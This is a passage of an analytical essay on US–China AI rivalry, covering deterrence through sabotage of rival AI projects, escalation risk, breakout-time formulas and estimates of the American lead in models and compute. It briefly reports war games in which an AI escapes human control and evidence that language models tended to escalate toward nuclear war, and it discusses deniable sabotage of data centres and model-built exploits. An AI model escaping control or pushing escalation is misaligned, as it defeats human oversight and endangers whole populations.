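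The other 748 cases fall into three groups. In 300, China does not feel threatened enough to act. In 280, it feels threatened but does nothing, or does too little to cause a six-month delay. In the remaining 168, China does serious damage and the United States refuses to back down. Nuclear war is most likely in these 168 cases, though not all of them would end in it. On Delaney's figures, a successful Chinese attack leads to this kind of standoff 40% of the time.

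Delaney also describes the 25% as the chance that these pressures slow AI by at least six months. But by his definition of the second step, that much delay would happen in 42% of cases, whether or not the United States gave way. The estimate may also leave out cases in which American leaders expected an attack and decided not to race. China would then have got what it wanted without acting, an outcome the three steps do not account for separately.

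The result depends heavily on numbers that nobody can measure. The table shows how the 25% changes if one or all of the judgments shift by 20 percentage points.

| Judgment changed | 20 points lower | 20 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to be disempowered (70%) | 18% | 32% |
| China acts effectively (60%) | 17% | 34% |
| The United States backs down (60%) | 17% | 34% |
| All three | 8% | 58% |

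The overall chance that the United States would back down is a poor measure of how dangerous the confrontation would be, because the three probabilities behind it may not move in the same direction. If both governments became convinced that superintelligence would decide who ruled the world, China would be more likely to act, but the United States would be less likely to give in. Suppose the three probabilities were 90%, 80% and 40%. The overall chance would be 29%, close to Delaney's figure, but the chance of a successful attack followed by a refusal to back down would rise from 17% to 43%.

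The probabilities could be different with the countries reversed, because the United States would have less reason to fear being disempowered by a Chinese project that was behind its own. If the first probability were 40% and the others stayed the same, the overall figure would fall to 14%. A lead can make enforcement easier but also make the leader less willing to take the risk.

The Cold War cases are mainly evidence about whether a frightened state would act. In all three, the stronger state was worried about its rival but did not attack the nuclear programme. Three cases are too few to estimate a probability, and a government could do more to a data centre by hacking than Kennedy could have done to a uranium plant. But Delaney requires a six-month delay, which hacking alone might not achieve if developers could restore their work from backups.

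War games offer some evidence about how leaders might respond once an attack had begun. In the tabletop exercises MIRI described, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other and both carried on more slowly. That outcome is closer to Delaney's standoff than to either side backing down. In Kokotajlo's roughly 100 games, players quite often agreed to stop, but usually only after an AI had escaped human control. Such games can reveal moves that planners had overlooked, but they are less useful for estimating how often a real president would back down, because the players do not face the consequences of a nuclear war.

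### What raises or lowers the risk

China's nuclear test gave American officials an obvious deadline. Satellites photographed a test tower at Lop Nur, in western China, about two months beforehand, and as the test approached, officials took the question to the president for a decision. AI development may never create such a deadline. Delaney points out that a state could enlarge its data centres and training runs a little at a time, so that no single step seemed worth a war. A rival might then wait too long, or act suddenly over a step that the state considered routine.

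Hendrycks and Khoja argued that a limit can deter without being exact. A state could show a rival roughly where the limit is by starting with minor sabotage. But China's reaction to Soviet hints in 1969 is a reason for caution. China dismissed the hints for months, then responded to later ones by preparing for nuclear war.

*Against racing to AGI* argues that deterrence works only if leaders on both sides already believe superintelligence would be extremely dangerous or decisive, and warns that there may always be somebody who has not understood this. A government that saw its largest data centre as an ordinary business investment would probably see an attack on it as unprovoked.

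The risk of an attack also depends on how fast AI improves. If progress is slow, China may expect to keep up by copying or stealing American models, and so see no need to attack. If progress is very sudden, China may not notice in time. Delaney thinks an acceleration lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond. The risk may therefore be highest at an intermediate speed, when a rival can see that it is losing and can still respond.

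A large data centre that trains a dangerous model might also serve banks, hospitals and perhaps the armed forces. Delaney notes that an attack might seem more aggressive than the attacker intended, because AI is so closely connected to economic and military power. A state could reduce this danger by keeping frontier training in separate buildings, but that would make it easier for a rival to attack the training without disrupting other services.

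Building data centres in remote places would reduce deaths from an attack, but it might not make the attack look limited. China's nuclear plants were far inland, so American bombers would have had to fly deep into the country to reach them. Robert Johnson feared that Beijing or Moscow would mistake this for the start of a much larger war. Missiles could cause the same confusion. According to IAPS, the United States apparently could not tell whether a long-range Chinese missile carried a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so a conventional strike on an American data centre could look like a nuclear attack until the missile landed.

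Deniable sabotage avoids some of these problems. Delaney's examples include secretly paying criminals to cut fibre-optic cables or damage a data centre's connection to the power grid. In 1964 Johnson considered covert action the most politically feasible option, provided the United States could disassociate itself from it. But he thought it would be hard to coordinate nearly simultaneous raids on several plants, and an attacker trying to disable many data centres would have the same difficulty. The victim might also blame the wrong country. And if it does not know who caused the damage or why, it does not know what it would have to stop doing to prevent more.

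A public warning makes the demand clear but gives the rival time to prepare. In September 1964 a senior official suggested that the secretary of state hint in a speech at an attack. Johnson objected that this could help China foil the attack and would give it a justification for building the bomb. A warned AI developer could copy its models to other sites within hours, much faster than China could have moved a uranium plant. A warning would therefore suit a threat of punishment better than an attack meant to destroy the project.

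Delaney also discusses a policy that would let rivals use cyberattacks instead of missiles. A government that wanted mutual deterrence to work could choose not to give its AI projects the highest level of computer security, so that rivals could monitor and disrupt them.

Whether the enforcing state limits its own AI development may matter as much as how it enforces limits on its rival. Delaney expects that if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own, the United States would probably escalate. If China offered to limit its own development too, the United States could accept a shared slowdown without appearing to surrender. American leaders could say they were slowing down for their own safety reasons.

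The United States faced a similar problem in 1963. It wanted Soviet help against China's bomb while planning a NATO nuclear force that would give West Germany a say in using nuclear weapons. The Soviet ambassador complained that the plan made it harder for his government to deal with China's ambitions. Kennedy was willing to consider dropping the force, but his secretary of state objected that the allies were too deeply involved. Dropping it might not have been enough to win Soviet help, because the Soviet Union had other reasons to refuse, including not wanting to be seen turning against another communist country.

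A promise not to exploit superintelligence would be harder to believe than a promise to cancel a weapon, because nobody could hold a state to its word once it had a decisive strategic advantage. Delaney suggests that the United States could train its AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block attempts to build systems without that rule. China would have to be able to verify this, and American leaders might not want to limit themselves so much.

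### The risk of war if nobody intervenes

Declining to enforce limits could also lead to war. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if states believe the winner of an unchecked race will dominate everyone else, a state that is losing has a reason to attack, even if it never announced a policy of sabotage. The danger is greater if the leader cannot convincingly promise to leave that state alone.

A race could also cause a war that nobody planned. Swarms of autonomous weapons could do great damage without clearly crossing the threshold for nuclear retaliation, until the victim threatened it to stop the attacks. Armed forces might let AI make more decisions in order to react faster, leaving leaders less time to use a hotline or notice a mistake. In their paper, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite evidence from 2024 that language models had a worrying tendency to escalate towards nuclear war. Models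 have changed a great deal since then, so that finding may not apply to the systems armies would use now. Even without it, rivals in a hurry have less time and goodwill for defusing a crisis.

They conclude that they cannot tell whether deterrence or racing brings the greater risk of nuclear escalation. One difficulty is that enforcement may fail, leaving the race to continue afterwards. Suppose an unchecked race has a probability *r* of causing a major war, enforcement has a probability *w* of causing one itself, and, if it does not, it ends the race with probability *s*. Enforcement reduces the total risk of war only if

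*w* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *s*)*r* < *r*

If the race has a 10% chance of ending in war and enforcement is certain to stop it, enforcement is safer as long as its own risk of causing war is below 10%. If enforcement has only a 50% chance of stopping the race, its own risk must be below about 5%, and if it has a 25% chance, below about 3%. These numbers are invented, but they show why attacks that merely delay a project are hard to justify as a way of preventing war. The formula probably understates the danger of enforcement, because it assumes that a failed attempt leaves the race no more dangerous than before, whereas a rival that had just lost some of its data centres would probably be more suspicious and more willing to take risks.

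Both sides face danger from unsafe superintelligence as well as from war. Delaney observes that someone who thinks developers are very unlikely to make superintelligence safe without a long pause might accept some risk of escalation to get one, while someone who thinks a nuclear war would be even worse might prefer to let the race continue. Two governments could therefore agree on how likely each outcome is and still disagree about whether to attack.

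## How large a lead each task requires

A state can stop a rival's secret AI project only if it finds the project, decides what to do and acts before the project succeeds. As a formula, enforcement needs

detection time + decision time + action time < breakout time

Detection time runs from the start of the rival's project until the enforcing state is convinced it exists. Decision time is how long the government then takes to choose a response, and action time is how long the response takes to stop the work. Breakout time, a term from nuclear policy, is how long the rival needs from the start of the project to reach the dangerous capability. In the examples below, that capability is fully automated AI research.

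The enforcing state's lead affects the formula only by changing these times, most directly when the rival works in the open. As with Toner's adaptation buffers, a leader eight months ahead has about eight months to decide and act after its own developers build a dangerous capability, or longer if forecasts gave earlier warning.

Eight months is a short time for a decision like this. American officials spent at least 17 months in 1963 and 1964 considering an attack on China's nuclear programme before deciding against it. Israel was faster in 2007, when it bombed Syria's reactor about six months after reportedly obtaining photographs of it, but by then Syria had been building it for years.

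### Where a covert project starts

Suppose, using invented times, that inspectors take ten months to find a covert project, the government takes three more to decide what to do, and stopping the work takes another two, for a total of 15 months. Suppose also that a leading developer is 24 months from automated AI research. The covert project has a tenth of that developer's compute, so it works at about a sixth of the speed, by the AI Futures Project's best guess.

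If the covert project starts now, it needs 12 years, and the government has more than a decade to spare. If the project starts when the leading developer is two months from automated research, and the project has copied everything until then, it needs 12 months, and the government would be three months too late. The chips and inspectors are the same in both cases.

If inspectors instead had a 5% chance of finding the project each month, and the government still needed five months to decide and act, it would have only a 30% chance of stopping the 12-month project in time but would almost certainly stop the 12-year one. An agreement that halts AI progress years before automated research therefore demands much less of its inspectors than one that halts it just before.

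A covert project could also start with a lot of hardware by recent standards. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 386,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025, and that it used about half of the 2025 total for research and training. The 500,000 hidden chips in the AI Futures Project's scenario would be nearly 60% of the amount OpenAI used for research and training in 2025. Leading developers will have far more by 2029, but the hidden chips would be enough to continue developing a stolen model.

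### Attacks that have to be repeated

If the rival can restart a project, the enforcing state must be able to stop it repeatedly. Let *g* be the number of months each attack sets the project back, and *m* the number of months before the enforcing state can attack again. The project advances *m* months between attacks, so the enforcing state can hold it off indefinitely only if *g* is at least as large as *m*.

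If each attack delays the rival's project by 12 months and attacks come nine months apart, the rival never finishes. If each attack delays it by only six months, a project that was 15 months from success at the first attack still succeeds 45 months after that attack, despite being attacked five times. In practice, the delay per attack (*g*) would probably fall and the time between attacks (*m*) would probably rise, because the rival would disperse its chips and hide them better.

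The attacks on Iran seem to fail this test. American intelligence estimated that the June 2025 strikes set Iran's nuclear program back by only about six months, and the next campaign began eight months later. If Iran had been working on a bomb as fast as it could, the attacks would have slowed it but not stopped it. Iran may have chosen not to work that fast, and the formula doesn't account for that choice.

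An AI lead could improve both numbers by helping the enforcing state find new targets and software flaws. But the strike model's delays of about one to five years depend mainly on how many chips and factories the attacker destroys and how fast the rival replaces them.

### The American lead in models

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to an Epoch AI index that combines the results of many tests. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. These figures cover models released up to December 2025.

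The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI (2026), got a similar result in April 2026 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested. It put the model about eight months behind. CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, as if the models were students taking an exam. The chance that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is 1/(1 + *e*^(δ − θ)). By CAISI's estimates, the American model GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving.

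DeepSeek's own tests suggested a gap of only two months. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and two of them use questions that are not public, so developers could not easily train on them. *How far behind are open models?* also finds a larger gap on private tests. Models that anyone can download, many of them Chinese, were eight to ten months behind on private tests and four to six months behind on public ones. The gap also varies by subject. DeepSeek's model matched GPT-5.5 in one mathematics competition, with 96% each, but solved only 32% of a set of hacking challenges, while GPT-5.5 solved 71%.

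In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and some people concluded that America had lost its lead. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that the model beat the best American ones in one ranking of web programming. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up. The analyst scaling01 is more doubtful in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), because Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot itself chose to publish.

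The gap in hacking was much wider. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test by the British and American governments in which models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models. The testers ran only a few kinds of test and did not express the gap in months.

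Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the best downloadable model of June 2026, China's GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind in hacking. Earlier downloadable models had been six to ten months behind. By October, GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on the index in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. A lead of four to eight months fits most of this evidence. That range may understate the lead the American government could use, because CAISI compared only publicly released models.

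The lead is also easier to lose than the averages suggest. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. This suggests that Chinese developers can follow closely while they have access to those models but would fall further behind without it. IFP cites an American industry estimate that preventing such copying could add about seven months to the lead, and thinks tighter chip controls could add several more. In the best case the lead might exceed two years, but China could still erase it quickly by stealing a finished model.

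### The American lead in compute

The United States is further ahead in compute than in models, though estimates differ on how far. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch also estimates that China had 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, which made up about a third of its compute. This implies that China had around two million H100-equivalents in total, or a tenth of what chip companies had sold worldwide.

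IFP puts the American advantage in compute at about ten to one. The advantage in producing compute is larger, between 50 and 100 to one, but China also gets American chips through approved sales, smuggling and cloud rental, and has had chips made at foreign factories. The White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. If so, Kimi K3 is better evidence of what Chinese developers can do with rented American hardware than of what they could do without it.

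Rented compute is the largest unknown. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be renting between 670,000 and nine million H100-equivalents from American cloud companies. At the top of that range, they would have more than half of the world's compute. ChinaTalk's estimate of about a million rented abroad is more believable because it fits what China's AI services seem to need. Still, the American government apparently does not know the true figure.

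Forecasts of the American advantage under stricter controls differ by a factor of ten. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a forecast of about 11 to one, while IFP thinks the advantage could exceed 100 to one. The two forecasts may measure different things, since China would keep the chips it already had. Anthropic also cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, produces 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

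The gap between individual companies can be just as wide. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

### What six months is worth

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it would take a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. In November 2026 METR reported that time horizons on its mostly software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a six-month lead means a time horizon about 3.2 times as long (2^(6/3.6)). If the leader's model has a time horizon of 27 hours, about the longest METR found for public models, the rival's is about eight and a half hours.

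That advantage is valuable in programming, but it is weak evidence of military power. A model that can work alone for 27 hours might write better software for analysing sonar, but it can't put sensors in the ocean. The rival could also assign several people to the tasks its own model can't finish, which would take time and money but wouldn't leave it defenceless.

For some tasks, though, a threefold difference may decide whether a state can do them at all. The leading American models could take full control of the browser software in about half the cases, and Kimi K3 never could. Anthropic argues that a government can put a new capability of this kind to military use within weeks. That is plausible for hacking, which needs little besides the model and access to the target's network, but much less plausible for missile defence.

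Automated AI research could turn the same six months into a much larger lead. Eth and Davidson estimate that AI software has recently been doubling in efficiency about every six months, and that automation could make this progress three to six times as fast. Suppose progress became four times as fast, and the leader automated its research six months before its rival. By the time the rival reached the same point, the leader would have made another two years' worth of progress at the old pace, and its software would be 16 times as efficient as the rival's. Without the speedup, it would be only twice as efficient.

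If the rival could then improve at the same speed, it would still be only six months behind. The leader would have about six months to make its 16-fold advantage last, for example by disabling the rival's data centres or building weapons the rival could not match. Disabling the data centres might be possible in that time, but building the weapons would probably take longer because it depends on factories.

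The speedup may not have begun. IFP reports that Anthropic's tests show faster progress since its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months is also much shorter than the figure of about seven months that IFP used earlier in the year, although METR has since added harder tasks. Even full automation might only keep progress at its present rate, for instance if developers ran short of useful data.

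### RAND's model of economic dominance

A leader might also win slowly, by becoming so rich that its rival could no longer compete. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma 2026), simulates this with two economies in which AI can do all human work. The model tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, adoption and hardware. As adoption widens, developers learn how to improve their AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware.

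The most important number in the model, λ, is the rate at which a gap in AI quality grows or shrinks if nothing else changes. A negative λ means the follower catches up by copying, while a positive λ means the leader's better AI helps it pull further ahead. Sytsma measures the gap as a logarithm, so at the highest value tested, 0.5 a year, a twofold advantage would become fourfold in about 1.4 years and 16-fold in 2.8. At the lowest value, −0.3, the logarithmic gap would halve every 2.3 years.

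Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with head starts of three, six, 12 or 24 months. The follower eventually caught up in about 20% of them, however long the head start was. With fast investment, the leader became at least 100 times as rich within 20 years in 46% of runs with a three-month head start and 62% of runs with a 24-month one. Making the head start eight times as long therefore raised that share by only 16 percentage points.

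Whether AI improvement reinforced itself mattered much more. Of the 2,024 runs that ended in a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive λ, meaning that improvement was self-reinforcing. Sytsma drew λ evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so about five-eighths of all runs should have had a positive value. That implies that roughly 78% of the self-reinforcing runs reached a hundredfold gap, against about 5% of the others. A different range for λ would have given a very different figure from 46%, so the 46% does not forecast how often a small lead would bring dominance.

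In the model, a three-month head start means three months in which the leader improves faster for outside reasons, not AI that is three months ahead. At the most favourable setting, a three-month head start would leave the leader's AI about 28% better than the follower's, and a 24-month head start would leave it about seven times better. The present American lead of four to eight months does not correspond to any one of these cases.

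Even when AI improvement reinforced itself, the leader took about ten years on average to become 100 times as rich. An enforcing state would have to find and stop a dangerous project long before that. Such wealth might eventually pay for the satellites and interceptors that a disarming strike needs, but Sytsma does not claim that the richer side could force the other to obey. The model leaves out war and alliances and assumes that nobody loses control of AI.

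Sytsma also tested whether the follower could hold the leader back once the leader was five times as rich. The strongest measures, which limited the leader's chips and slowed its research, prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without self-reinforcing improvement but in only 12% of those with it. Acting earlier helped. A state that is behind may therefore be able to block its rival's project for only a limited time, which gives it a reason to act before the evidence is clear.

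None of this shows how far ahead a state must be to disarm a nuclear power. Aschenbrenner bases his estimate of one to three years on an analogy with the Gulf War, and nobody can convert months of progress in AI models into a probability of finding a submarine.

### Four tasks and three kinds of target

The table gives the AI lead each task seems to need. "Evidence" means past cases or measurements support the entry, although most of them concern technologies other than AI. "Judgment" means the entry depends mainly on reasoning about things no state has tried.

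| Task | Terrorist or criminal group | State without nuclear weapons | Nuclear power such as China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a dangerous project | A lead helps little if the group can run a downloaded model (judgment) | None for known sites, where inspectors matter more (evidence) | None for large known sites (evidence); perhaps months for hidden ones (judgment) |
| Disrupting it | None, but copies of the model may survive (judgment) | Little or none for an attacker that controls the air (evidence) | Months for a short delay by hacking; control of the air for a long one (judgment) |
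| Defending against its AI | Months for important software; a year or more for a new vaccine (evidence) | Months for software (judgment); a large lead did not stop Iran's drones (evidence) | Months for software; for a missile shield, about as much as disarming (judgment) |
| Disarming the target | None if the state can find the group (evidence) | None with enough conventional superiority, as in Iraq (evidence) | Probably years, plus large numbers of new sensors and weapons (judgment) |

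The entries for nuclear powers are the least certain because the successful attacks were all on countries that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. The "months" entry for hacking is also a guess, because a Chinese project would be on guard, whereas the American models succeeded against Chrome in a test with no defenders. A military data centre might also be disconnected from the internet.

Defence against small groups has a clearer time limit. Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer match the best models within a year. A government that used the present lead to prepare would therefore have about a year before a group could run an equally capable model in private, where no cloud company could notice.

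Part of that year may not help people who install updates late. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could use security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users to build working attacks for about $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best models in hacking, but it did not have to discover the flaws because the fixes revealed them.
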